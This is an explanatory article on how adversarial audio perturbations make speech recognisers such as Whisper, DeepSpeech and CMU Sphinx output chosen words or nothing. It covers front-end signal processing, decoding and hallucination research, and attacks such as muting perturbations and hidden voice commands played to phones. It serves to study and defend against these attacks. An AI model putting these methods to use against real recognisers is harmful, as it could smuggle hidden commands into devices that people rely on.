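# How altered spectrograms make speech recognisers output chosen words

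## How does a speech recogniser turn sound into a grid of numbers?

Automatic speech recognition software converts speech into text. Phone and home assistants, dictation, video captions and meeting transcripts all depend on it. Almost all current recognisers are neural networks, which developers train on recordings paired with transcripts until they predict the transcripts well, rather than writing rules for telling words apart. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training OpenAI's recogniser Whisper this way on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet.

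Small, deliberately computed changes to the input of networks of this kind can change the output entirely while a person notices little. Researchers learned this mostly from image classifiers, then found that it also holds for speech. An attacker can alter a song, noise or an ordinary sentence so that it sounds roughly the same to people, but a recogniser outputs words that nobody said, or no words at all.

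In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) point out that image classifiers nearly always work on raw pixels, whereas audio models often take their input from a signal-processing stage that experts designed by hand and that training does not change. This stage, called the front end, turns the waveform into a grid of energies over time and frequency. The network receives only the grid, so it cannot distinguish between two sounds that produce the same one.

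*Speech Processing, Transmission and Quality Aspects (STQ); Distributed speech recognition* (2003), a published standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), gives a formula for every step. Under this standard, the phone computes the features and sends them, instead of the sound, to a recogniser elsewhere. Whisper uses most of the same steps with small changes.

### From air pressure to a spectrogram

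A microphone converts changing air pressure into a changing voltage $x_c(t)$, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. With a sampling rate of $f_s$ measurements per second, the digital signal is

$$x[n] = x_c(n/f_s)$$

with each value rounded to an integer, commonly one of the 65,536 that fit in 16 bits. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (2025) gives the rule that governs the choice of rate: a wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so the highest frequency a recording can represent is half its sampling rate. Telephone networks pass only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, and 8,000 samples per second are enough for them. Microphone speech usually gets 16,000. Whisper resamples everything to that rate, so nothing above 8,000 Hz reaches the model, although most people can hear well beyond it and some of the information in speech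 lies there.

The front end then cuts the signal into frames. Speech changes constantly, but over a few hundredths of a second it is steady enough to have a meaningful mix of frequencies. Frame number $m$ consists of $N$ samples, and each frame starts $H$ samples after the one before:

$$x_m[n] = x[mH + n], \qquad 0 \le n < N$$

ETSI sets $N = 400$ and $H = 160$ at 16,000 samples per second, so a 25-millisecond frame starts every 10 milliseconds. Whisper, released almost twenty years later, uses the same values. Since 400 is two and a half times 160, each sample falls into two or three frames. Changing one sample therefore changes two or three columns of the grid, so an attacker who edits the waveform cannot change one column without also changing its neighbours.

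Cutting a wave off abruptly creates a jump at each end of the frame, and in the next step that jump would show up as frequencies that were never in the sound. To prevent this, the front end multiplies each frame by a window that shrinks the samples towards the edges. The standard's choice is the Hamming window:

$$w[n] = 0.54 - 0.46\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N-1}\right)$$

Whisper has the closely related Hann window, which goes all the way down to zero. Little information goes missing here, because a sample near the edge of one frame is near the middle of another. (The standard also filters out any constant offset and boosts high frequencies before windowing. Whisper does neither.)

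Next comes the discrete Fourier transform. Any waveform is a sum of sine waves, and the transform finds how much of each frequency a frame contains:

$$X_m[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\,x_m[n]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

Here $j$ is the square root of minus one and $k$ numbers the frequencies, or bins. Applying this operation to one frame after another is called the short-time Fourier transform. With 400 samples per frame at Whisper's rate, the bins are 40 Hz apart, and 201 of them cover the range from zero to 8,000 Hz. The remaining bins mirror these and add no information. ETSI first pads each frame with zeros to 512 samples to allow a faster algorithm, so its bins are about 31 Hz apart.

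Up to this point the process is reversible, apart from the rounding and the lost high frequencies. Each $X_m[k]$ is a complex number and holds two facts about its frequency: how strong it is, and where in its cycle it stands when the frame begins. The strength is the magnitude,

$$|X_m[k]| = \sqrt{\mathrm{Re}(X_m[k])^2 + \mathrm{Im}(X_m[k])^2}$$

and the position in the cycle is the phase. The front end keeps the magnitude, which Whisper then squares to get an energy, and throws the phase away. The grid of magnitudes or energies is the spectrogram.

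Turning a waveform upside down, so that every sample changes sign, leaves the spectrogram exactly the same, because every $X_m[k]$ changes sign but keeps its magnitude. The spectrogram still holds some information about phase, because the frames overlap and the magnitudes in neighbouring frames limit what the phases can have been. Software can therefore rebuild a serviceable waveform from magnitudes alone. Someone who wants to change the sound without changing the spectrogram has some freedom to do so, but less than the number of missing phases would suggest.

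### Mel bands, logarithms and cepstra

Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. The mel scale, which psychologists proposed in the 1930s, spaces frequencies so that equal steps sound like equal steps in pitch. The usual formula is

$$\mathrm{mel}(f) = 2595\,\log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right) = 1127\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

On this scale, 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mels and 8,000 Hz is only 2,840 mels. The lowest eighth of Whisper's frequency range therefore takes up more than a third of the scale, while the upper half takes up about a quarter.

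A front end applies the scale through a mel filter bank, a set of overlapping triangles. Band $b$ has a triangle $H_b[k]$ that rises from zero at the centre of the band below, peaks at its own centre and falls to zero at the centre of the band above. The output of the band is a weighted sum:

$$S_m[b] = \sum_k H_b[k]\,|X_m[k]|^p$$

with $p = 1$ in the standard and $p = 2$ in Whisper. ETSI has 23 bands, starting at 64 Hz. The original Whisper has 80.

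The sum discards the distribution of energy inside a band, and it loses more detail at high frequencies. Whisper's triangles follow a variant of the mel scale that is linear below 1,000 Hz, where each triangle is about 75 Hz wide. That is barely two bins, so almost no detail is lost. The highest triangle is nearly 600 Hz wide and combines about fifteen bins into one number. Energy can move within that range without changing the output, as long as the weighted total stays the same.

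The front end then takes the logarithm:

$$L_m[b] = \log\big(\max(S_m[b], \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small floor that keeps the logarithm of silence from running off to minus infinity. Loudness as people perceive it is roughly logarithmic, which is one reason for the step. The other is practical. Moving closer to the microphone multiplies all the energies by some factor, and after the logarithm this only adds a constant. The result is the log-mel spectrogram, the input of most recognisers discussed below.

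The logarithm helps an attacker because it makes the same quiet noise change the features far more in the gaps of speech than at its peaks. If energies simply add, a perturbation that adds 0.01 units to a cell holding 1 unit raises its base-10 logarithm by about 0.004. Adding the same amount to a cell holding 0.01 units raises the logarithm by 0.3, about seventy times as much.

Whisper limits this effect for the quietest cells by setting a floor 80 decibels (a factor of 100 million) below the loudest cell in the segment and raising any lower value to that floor. A single loud sound can therefore flatten very faint detail anywhere in the same half-minute. Finally, Whisper rescales the values to a range of roughly −1 to 1.

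Older recognisers went one step further and computed mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. They treated the log-mel values of a frame as if they were themselves a short signal and applied a cosine transform to them. In the version of ETSI, with 23 bands numbered by $b$,

$$C_m[i] = \sum_{b=1}^{23} L_m[b]\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi i}{23}(b - 0.5)\right), \qquad 0 \le i \le 12$$

The low-numbered coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which comes from the position of the tongue and lips and so identifies the speech sound. The high-numbered coefficients describe fast ripples across the spectrum, which come mainly from the pitch of the voice. Keeping only the first 13 of 23 coefficients removes most of these ripples. The coefficients are also largely uncorrelated, unlike neighbouring mel bands. Many systems add the rate of change of each coefficient and the rate of change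 of that rate. Jurafsky and Martin describe the common 39-number version, which has 12 coefficients and an energy value, each with its two rates of change.

A recogniser of that generation needed little of the sound. The standard's features take up 4,800 bits per second after compression, while the same speech stored as 16-bit samples at 16,000 per second takes up 256,000 bits per second.

### What Whisper and newer recognisers take in

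Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, padding shorter recordings with silence and splitting longer ones. At 16,000 samples per second, each segment has 480,000 samples. One frame every 160 samples gives 3,000 frames. Each frame has 80 frequency bands, so the grid contains 240,000 numbers.

Before the mel filter bank, there are 3,000 frames of 201 magnitudes, or 603,000 numbers, which is more than the 480,000 samples in the recording. Pooling the magnitudes into bands reduces the total to 240,000. A smooth function from 480,000 numbers to 240,000 cannot give every input its own output. Near a typical recording, there are other waveforms that produce the same grid, and they can vary in roughly 240,000 independent directions. We can't tell from these counts alone how many of them sound different to a person.

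Later versions have a finer grid. According to Hugging Face's model card *Whisper large-v3*, that version takes 128 mel bands instead of 80, with almost no other change to the architecture. Each segment then has 384,000 numbers, still a fifth fewer than its audio samples. The faster variant described in Hugging Face's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* is the same model with 4 decoding layers instead of 32, so it takes the same input. Jurafsky and Martin give 80 and 128 as typical band counts for log-mel systems.

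Many recognisers of 2025 and 2026 feed a large language model, which has made the term "front end" slightly ambiguous. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the speech tokenizer, a trained network that encodes speech for the language model, often as discrete symbols. The paper names Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR as a recogniser with such a component. The distinction between the tokenizer and a fixed mel filter bank in front of it matters when deciding which part is at fault, because retraining can change only the tokenizer.

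Some models don't use a fixed spectrogram. One is wav2vec 2.0, which learns directly from raw audio and which Radford and colleagues cite as the best-known example of its approach. In such models, trained convolutional layers replace the filter bank. HuBERT, one of the four representations that Zhang and colleagues attack to prepare their audio, also takes raw waveforms as input. They attribute that audio's success on other systems partly to a "Mel-input bottleneck" that the encoders share. This explanation cannot apply to HuBERT, which has no Mel input, so at least some of the effect must have another source.

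### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker computes and adds to a recording $x$ in order to alter the output of a recogniser $f$. Abdullah and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the text $y$, the second term penalises large changes, and $c$ sets the balance between them. In a targeted attack, $y$ is a phrase the attacker chooses. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output counts as success, so $y$ is the correct transcript and the attacker flips the sign of the loss to push the output away from it. Targeted attacks are much harder because only one output matches the chosen phrase, while nearly every possible output is wrong. Silencing a recogniser falls somewhere between the two because it has a definite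 but very short target.

Solving the problem usually requires gradients, which show whether raising or lowering each audio sample would reduce the loss. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute these gradients exactly. Every step of the front end described above is differentiable except at a few points, such as the floor of the logarithm, so the gradient can pass back through the cosine transform, the logarithm, the mel bands and the Fourier transform to the individual samples.

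A black-box attack does not use the target model's parameters. One option is to send many slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from the changes in the output. Another is to prepare the audio on a surrogate model that the attacker can inspect and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues found that audio from gradient-based attacks almost never transferred between speech recognisers, even between two copies of one architecture trained separately on the same data. Zhang and colleagues report transfer across a range of current systems, though for an untargeted attack, which is easier to achieve. Their targets include commercial services such as GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and open models such as Qwen3-ASR. Anyone can download the open models' parameters, but the attack still counts as black-box because it did not use them.

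Most perturbations work on only one recording. A universal perturbation is a single sound that works on many recordings, whether an attacker adds it to them or plays it before them. In most experiments, researchers supply the audio as a file, so the recogniser receives exactly the samples they computed. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up, along with the room's echoes and noise.

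The usual measure of damage is the word error rate, WER:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

An empty transcript has a WER of 100 per cent, since every word is missing. Extra words can push the figure higher, and some attack papers report values near 200 per cent. A targeted attack aims to make the output match a chosen phrase, so WER against the original sentence is of little use in judging it. A paper may report WER against the chosen phrase, where a low value means the attack succeeded.

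WER also counts differences that no reader would call errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising details such as the spelling of contractions before scoring cut the measured WER by up to half on several datasets. An attack result therefore needs the WER for clean audio next to it. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) measured a WER of about 35 per cent for two small Whisper models on recorded talks with no attack. That seems far too high to come from recognition errors alone, and formatting differences probably account for much of it.

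### Two measures of loudness

An attack is only interesting if the change is quiet, and the literature measures quietness in two ways. One compares peaks. It takes the largest sample of the perturbation and the largest sample of the speech, and expresses their ratio in decibels:

$$P = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_n|\delta[n]|}{\max_n|x[n]|}$$

A perturbation quieter than the speech has a negative value, and −40 is quieter than −20. The other measure is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares total energies:

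$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_n x[n]^2}{\sum_n \delta[n]^2}$$

Here the speech is on top, so quieter perturbations have higher values. But flipping the sign does not convert one measure into the other. Write $K$ for the ratio of a signal's peak to its root-mean-square level, in decibels. Then, for the same stretch of audio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = -P + K_\delta - K_x$$

and $K$ can be almost anything. Take ten seconds of speech with a peak ten times its root-mean-square level, so that $K_x$ is 20, and a perturbation with $P = -30$. If the perturbation is a steady hiss that sits at its maximum all the time, $K_\delta$ is zero and the SNR is 10 decibels: the hiss has a tenth of the energy of the speech, and anyone would hear it. If it is a click one sample long, $K_\delta$ is about 52 and the SNR is 62. The peak figure is the same in both cases. Optimised perturbations tend towards the hiss,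 because an attacker with a cap on the peak has every reason to use the whole allowance at every sample.

Papers combine the measures in different ways. Zhang and colleagues cap the peak, penalise the energy and report SNR. Wong and Shen cap the peak at a fixed fraction of the largest value the file format can hold. Their cap of 0.02, taken from earlier work, is 34 decibels below that maximum however loud the speech is, so the same perturbation is louder relative to a quiet talker. Their perturbation also plays before the speech. SNR fits that case badly because the two sounds never overlap, and lengthening the speech would raise the ratio without making the perturbation quieter.

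## How do the features become words from a fixed vocabulary?

A log-mel spectrogram has a hundred frames for every second of sound, and a person says only two or three words in that time. Nothing in the spectrogram marks where one word ends and the next begins. Developers use three main methods to turn frames into words, and an attacker has to change something different in each.

### Separate models for sounds and words

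Until the mid-2010s, most recognisers divided the work among several parts. The acoustic model compared each frame with the speech sounds of the language, called phones, and scored how well each one fitted. A pronunciation dictionary listed every word the system could output, together with its phones. The language model, which developers estimated from large amounts of written text, gave the probability of each word after the words before it. A search program then looked for the word sequence $W$ that best explained the features $X$:

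$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here $P(X \mid W)$ comes from the acoustic model and the dictionary, and $P(W)$ from the language model. A phone spans more frames when someone speaks slowly, so the search also tried many ways of stretching each word's phones over the frames.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives "the sky" transcribed as "this guy" as an example of a mishearing. The two phrases have nearly the same phones. Suppose the features fit "this guy" three times as well as "the sky", but the language model makes "the sky" a hundred times as likely after the words "clouds in". The product favours "the sky" by about 33 to 1, so the recogniser outputs "the sky". Language models correct many errors this way, but they also make part of every transcript come from statistics about text instead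 of the sound.

### A character for every frame

To train an acoustic model, developers had to work out which phone each frame belonged to, because transcripts do not contain that information. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) removes this step by training one network directly on recordings and their transcripts, without timings. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the method for DeepSpeech, a recogniser that takes in 50 frames per second. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, and a blank that stands for no character.

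An alignment is a string with one symbol for each frame. To turn it into text, the recogniser merges any run of the same symbol into one and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "aab--b" becomes "abb", because the dashes keep the two b's apart. Every double letter needs at least one blank between the two letters, or "hello" would come out as "helo".

Write $q_t(s)$ for the probability of symbol $s$ in frame $t$, and $\Pi(p)$ for the set of alignments that reduce to the phrase $p$. The probability of one alignment $\pi$ is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of the phrase is the sum over all its alignments:

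$$P(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t(\pi_t)$$

The sum has a huge number of terms. Even the word "cat" has about 23 million alignments in one second of audio at 50 frames per second. Dynamic programming still computes it quickly, because alignments that have reached the same letter at the same frame can share the rest of the calculation. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the sum,

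$$\ell_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x, p) = -\log P(p \mid x)$$

and developers train the network by making it small for the correct transcript. (An attacker can make it small for a different phrase by changing the audio instead of the network.)

After training, the recogniser has to find a probable phrase without knowing the answer. Take two frames, in each of which "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank has 0.6:

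| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.16 | a |
| a | blank | 0.24 | a |
| blank | a | 0.24 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.36 | nothing |

The text "a" has a total probability of 0.64. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame, which here is the blank both times, so it outputs nothing. This is the most probable alignment but not the most probable text. Beam search keeps several partial transcripts at once and adds up the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same text. In this example, a beam of two is enough to find "a".

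Because the formula multiplies the probabilities from each frame, it also treats the symbol in one frame as independent of the symbols in other frames, given the audio. The network can still learn some spelling because it takes the surrounding audio into account, but many CTC systems add a separate language model to the beam search to account for the dependencies between symbols that the formula leaves out.

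### One token after another

Whisper has an encoder, which processes the spectrogram, and a decoder, which produces the text. Two convolutional layers at the start of the encoder halve the number of time steps from 3,000 to 1,500, or one for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Later layers let each step use information from all the others. For the small model, Wolfram's *Whisper-V1 Multilingual Nets* gives the result as a grid of 1,500 by 768 numbers, which the encoder computes once per segment.

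The decoder then runs once for every token. Each time, it takes in the encoder's grid and all the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every item in the vocabulary. The program picks one and feeds it back in. Engineers call a model that works this way autoregressive. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), with $h$ for the encoder's output and $c$ for any tokens supplied at the start, the probability of a whole transcript is

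$$P(y_1, \dots, y_M \mid h, c) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(y_m \mid y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}, h, c)$$

This is the formula of a language model with audio as an extra input, and Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio conditional language model". It does the work of the old acoustic model, dictionary and language model together, so there is no separate $P(W)$ to inspect or switch off. Decoding stops when the decoder outputs the end-of-text token or reaches the program's maximum, which is 448 tokens by default in Hugging Face's *Whisper* documentation. The length of the sound does not limit the length of the text.

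Greedy decoding can go wrong here too. Suppose the first token is "the" with probability 0.6 or "a" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding chooses "the" and gets a total probability of 0.30, although starting with "a" would have given 0.36. Beam search keeps both beginnings until it can compare their continuations. Radford and colleagues used a beam of five for long recordings, and the average WER over seven collections fell from 11.0 to 10.6 per cent. Their program also decodes a segment again, with some randomness, if the tokens have a low average probability or the text is so repetitive that it compresses unusually well.

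### What is in Whisper's vocabulary

The multilingual model has 51,865 tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation. The positions that Wolfram lists, the control tokens in a copy of the tokenizer code on Hugging Face, and the count of timestamps in *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) together account for every one of them:

| Kind of token | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 50,257 | Words, pieces of words, punctuation, single bytes |
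| End of text | 1 | Stops decoding |
| Start of transcript | 1 | Starts decoding |
| Language | 99 | One for each language |
| Task | 2 | Transcribe, or translate into English |
| Other control tokens | 4 | No speech, no timestamps, and two markers for other kinds of text |
| Timestamps | 1,501 | 0 to 30 seconds in steps of 20 milliseconds |

Large models that add Cantonese have one more.

The text tokens come from byte-pair encoding, a method that starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A common word ends up as one token and a rare one as several. Most tokens that begin a word include the space before it. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) gives the example "This is a long pause.", which becomes "This", " is", " a", " long", " pause" and ".". Since the single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the tokens can spell any text in any script.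 Whisper's fixed vocabulary therefore doesn't rule out any phrase, unlike a pronunciation dictionary, which excludes every word it lacks.

The other 1,608 tokens are special tokens, which don't represent speech. Each transcript begins with the start token, followed by a language token, a task token and, if the user wants plain text, the no-timestamps token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Muting Whisper* that the English-only versions need just the start token. The program can set the language and task in advance or leave the language to the model. These choices affect all the tokens that follow. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) explains that after the token for French, French tokens have higher probabilities than those of other languages. The program can also place the text of the previous half-minute segment before the start token, which makes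 a name in that text more likely to appear in the next segment.

Some programs forbid certain tokens at certain points in the output. By default, Hugging Face's software doesn't allow the first token to be a bare space or the end-of-text token. A recogniser with that rule has to output at least one other token, even if the recording is silent.

### Text without speech

In early tests, Whisper often added the speaker's name to a transcript and nearly always got it wrong. Radford and colleagues explain that many transcripts in its training data included such names, but half a minute of audio is rarely enough to identify the speaker. The decoder had learned to include a name, so it produced a plausible one. Further training on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

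Researchers call text with no basis in the audio a hallucination. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large outside study of the problem. The team used 13,140 short segments from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They ran the segments through OpenAI's service twice in spring 2023, searched for passages that differed between the runs, and checked the candidates by hand. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". One transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added text about sticks dipped in egg wash.

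Koenecke and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. The rate was 1.7 per cent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for the control group. Of the affected transcripts, 38 per cent contained something harmful, such as violence, an invented illness or a link to a website. The true rate of hallucination was probably higher, because the method misses any that came out the same both times. The researchers suspected pauses as a cause, since recordings of people with aphasia were 41 per cent non-vocal, compared with 15 per cent for the control group. Within each group, though, the non-vocal share differed by less than two percentage points between segments with and without hallucinations. The link is statistically significant but explains little about any single segment.

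In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations, and services from five rival companies produced none on the same segments. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, though I would state that conclusion more weakly.

That conclusion rests on segments chosen because Whisper had failed on them. Its failures varied from run to run, so some would have disappeared on a second run without any improvement, and another recogniser would mostly fail on different segments. Newer evidence also counts against it. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, reports that four recognisers built on large language models, including Qwen3-ASR, output text for 25 to 36 per cent of files that contained only noise.

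The problem is easier to measure on recordings with no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript for these is empty, so any text is a hallucination. WER can't be used because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Barański and colleagues collected 301,317 files of noises, silence and natural sounds, excluding music and anything tagged as a human voice that might include speech. Whisper large-v3 output words or numbers for 40.3 per cent of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth. Another common output was a subtitle credit to the Amara.org community, which presumably comes from captions in the training data.

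Later studies found higher rates for the same model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports words in the output for 61.9 per cent of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0 per cent of 600 music clips and 89.9 per cent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88 per cent on its non-speech test set. Different recordings account for some of the gap, and settings may account for more. Barański and colleagues fixed the language to English and kept most of Whisper's default rules, while Zolkepli let the model choose the language and notes that common production software leaves out several of those rules. Counting a lone full stop as output also raises Zolkepli's figure for large-v3 to 100 per cent on all three sets, which is what a rule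 against ending the transcript at the first position would produce.

Whisper has a "no speech" token, and its training data included silent segments, but Radford and colleagues found the token's probability too unreliable to use alone. Their program treats a segment as silent only if that probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the output is below −1, equivalent to a typical probability of about 37 per cent per token. A stock phrase such as "thanks for watching" can easily score above −1, in which case it stays in the transcript.

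According to Zolkepli, the decoder falls back on its prior, the text it would find probable without any audio, whenever the sound gives it little information. Several of Barański and colleagues' results fit this. The kind of sound made only a moderate difference, with rates between 31 and 49 per cent, and cutting the same sound to a different length usually changed the text. When they added non-speech sound before or after real speech, a beam of five produced more detected hallucinations than greedy decoding, 28.2 per cent against 19.5, and the share of these that contained stock phrases doubled. This fits the explanation because a more thorough search for probable text finds more of the phrases that the decoder rates as probable.

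Aparin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier can detect hallucinations from the encoder's internal activations, and that it works better on the deeper layers. The relevant information is therefore preserved in the spectrogram and through the encoder, but the decoder uses it poorly. By shifting these activations, the researchers cut the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

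Removing silence beforehand also works well. Barański and colleagues tested a voice activity detector, a small program that finds the speech in a recording, on speech surrounded by other sounds. It reduced detected hallucinations from 21.3 to 0.2 per cent and word error rate from 104.8 to 8.0 per cent.

However, training a model to output nothing when there is no speech can make it miss real speech. In Zolkepli's tests, one Malay version of Whisper output words on only 9.3 per cent of the non-speech clips, but it recovered 41.1 per cent of phrases that people might really say, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by training on both non-speech audio with an empty transcript and synthetic speech that contained the stock phrases. The best resulting model output words on 2.4 per cent of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7 per cent of the phrases.

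### What an attacker has to change

In a recogniser with separate models, the altered audio has to fit the chosen words well enough to outweigh the language model's score. In the earlier example, the features fit "this guy" three times as well as "the sky", but the transcript still has "the sky". An attacker would have to raise that factor above a hundred or choose a phrase that the language model scores higher. No change to the audio can produce a word that isn't in the dictionary.

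To fool a greedy CTC decoder, the attacker must make the most probable symbols in each frame form a string that reduces to the target phrase. At 50 frames per second, the phrase can have at most 50 characters per second of audio. Within that limit, millions of alignments reduce to the same phrase, so the attacker can pick one that needs little change.

With beam search, the target phrase must instead have a higher total probability, summed over all its alignments, than any other phrase. In the two-frame example, greedy decoding outputs nothing when the blank's probability is above 0.5 in both frames. A decoder that adds up the alignments outputs nothing only when that probability is above about 0.71, the square root of one half. Audio that works against one decoder can therefore fail against the other, even when the network produces the same probabilities for both.

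With Whisper and greedy decoding, each target token has to be the most probable next token, given the audio and the target tokens before it. Sounds don't have to occur in particular frames. After "thanks for", a small change to the spectrogram is enough to make the decoder continue with "watching", while an unusual name may need a large change for every token. Changing an early token in the transcript also affects the probabilities of all later tokens.

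Audio cannot change a language or task token that the program has set in advance, because the decoder receives those tokens as input. The first position open to attack is the one right after them. Raina and colleagues targeted that position with a short sound that makes end-of-text the most probable token. If the program bars end-of-text from that position, the decoder must output at least one other token before the transcript can end.

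## Which sounds differ to a listener but look the same to the machine?

The front end turns many different waveforms into the same grid of numbers, but most of these matches don't help an attacker. Turning a waveform upside down, for example, doesn't change how it sounds to people either. An attacker needs a change that stops people from following the words but that the front end mostly removes. A sound changed this way is usually called a hidden voice command. The first researchers to look for these commands were thinking of phones. If a loudspeaker in a lift plays a command that sounds like noise to a phone's owner, the phone may carry it out before the owner knows to stop it.

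### Reversing a frame

Running the samples of a frame backwards does not change its Fourier magnitudes. A frame of only four samples, with no window, is enough to see this:

| Frequency bin | Samples 1, 2, 3, 4 | Samples 4, 3, 2, 1 | Magnitude of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 + 2j | 2 − 2j | 2.83 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 − 2j | 2 + 2j | 2.83 |

In general, if $X[k]$ is the transform of a frame of $N$ samples, the transform of the reversed frame is

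$$Y[k] = e^{j2\pi k/N}\,\overline{X[k]}$$

The bar means that the sign of the imaginary part flips. Neither that flip nor the factor in front affects the magnitude, and the Hamming window doesn't change this because it is symmetric. A click followed by a fading ring therefore gives the same spectrogram column as a ring that swells and ends in a click.

Reversing a single frame in time leaves its spectrogram column unchanged, but this doesn't extend to a whole recording, because frames overlap and reversing one changes its neighbours. An attacker can instead cut the recording into short stretches and reverse each one, though the match is only approximate. For a steady tone and stretches of $L$ seconds, most of the energy ends up within $1/(2L)$ Hz of the original frequency. That is 50 Hz for 10-millisecond stretches, which is a slight blur, but 500 Hz for 1-millisecond stretches, which is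 several times the width of Whisper's lower mel bands.

According to *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), listeners understand speech well when short stretches of it are reversed, but lose the words as the stretches get longer. Recognisers make most of their errors on very short and very long stretches. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) reports that neural recognisers follow the human pattern closely. Reversal therefore affects people and machines similarly over much of the range of stretch lengths.

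### Turning features back into sound

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues computed the MFCCs of a spoken command and then reversed the steps to turn them back into sound. (The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google".) The reverse steps cannot restore the detail that the MFCCs left out, so noise takes its place. A recogniser that uses similar features gets roughly the same input as from the original command, but a listener no longer hears the missing detail.

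The researchers made the features coarser by adjusting four settings, such as the length of a frame and the number of mel bands. They submitted the results to Google's speech service and looked for settings at which the service still returned the right words but people had trouble understanding them. They did not need to know how Google's model worked.

Much of the lost information is the pitch of the voice, which MFCCs barely describe. Speech with noise in place of pitch is close to a whisper, and people understand whispers. That may be why the method worked unevenly when a larger team, including all four original researchers, tested it in 2016. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues played three commands to a Samsung phone and an iPhone, both running Google's app, from about three metres away. Recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall played in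 the background, 15 decibels below the commands. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote down what they understood.

| Command | Version | Recognised by phones | Understood by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | Normal | 90% | 89% |
| | Obfuscated | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | Normal | 75% | 69% |
| | Obfuscated | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | Normal | 90% | 87% |
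| | Obfuscated | 40% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" did what an attacker would want. The phones recognised 95 per cent of the obfuscated plays and 90 per cent of the normal ones, a difference of just two plays out of 40. The phones missed most plays of the obfuscated "Call 911", and people understood it slightly better than the normal version. The researchers had judged it unintelligible before the test, but they were poor judges because they already knew what it was supposed to say. They also suspected that Americans recognise this phrase easily. Across all three commands, obfuscation cut recognition by the phones from 85 to 60 per cent and understanding by people from 81 to 41 per cent.

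The workers could replay each sound and earned a bonus for correct answers, so someone who hears a sound once in passing would probably understand less. The phones stopped responding when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away.

### Aiming past the features

The second attack in *Hidden Voice Commands* was white-box and targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser of the older kind with separate acoustic and language models. Each new frame in Sphinx brings 160 new samples but yields only 13 coefficients, so the sound can change a great deal without changing the coefficients. Carlini and colleagues used gradients to find samples whose coefficients matched those of a spoken command. The results were no better than with the black-box method.

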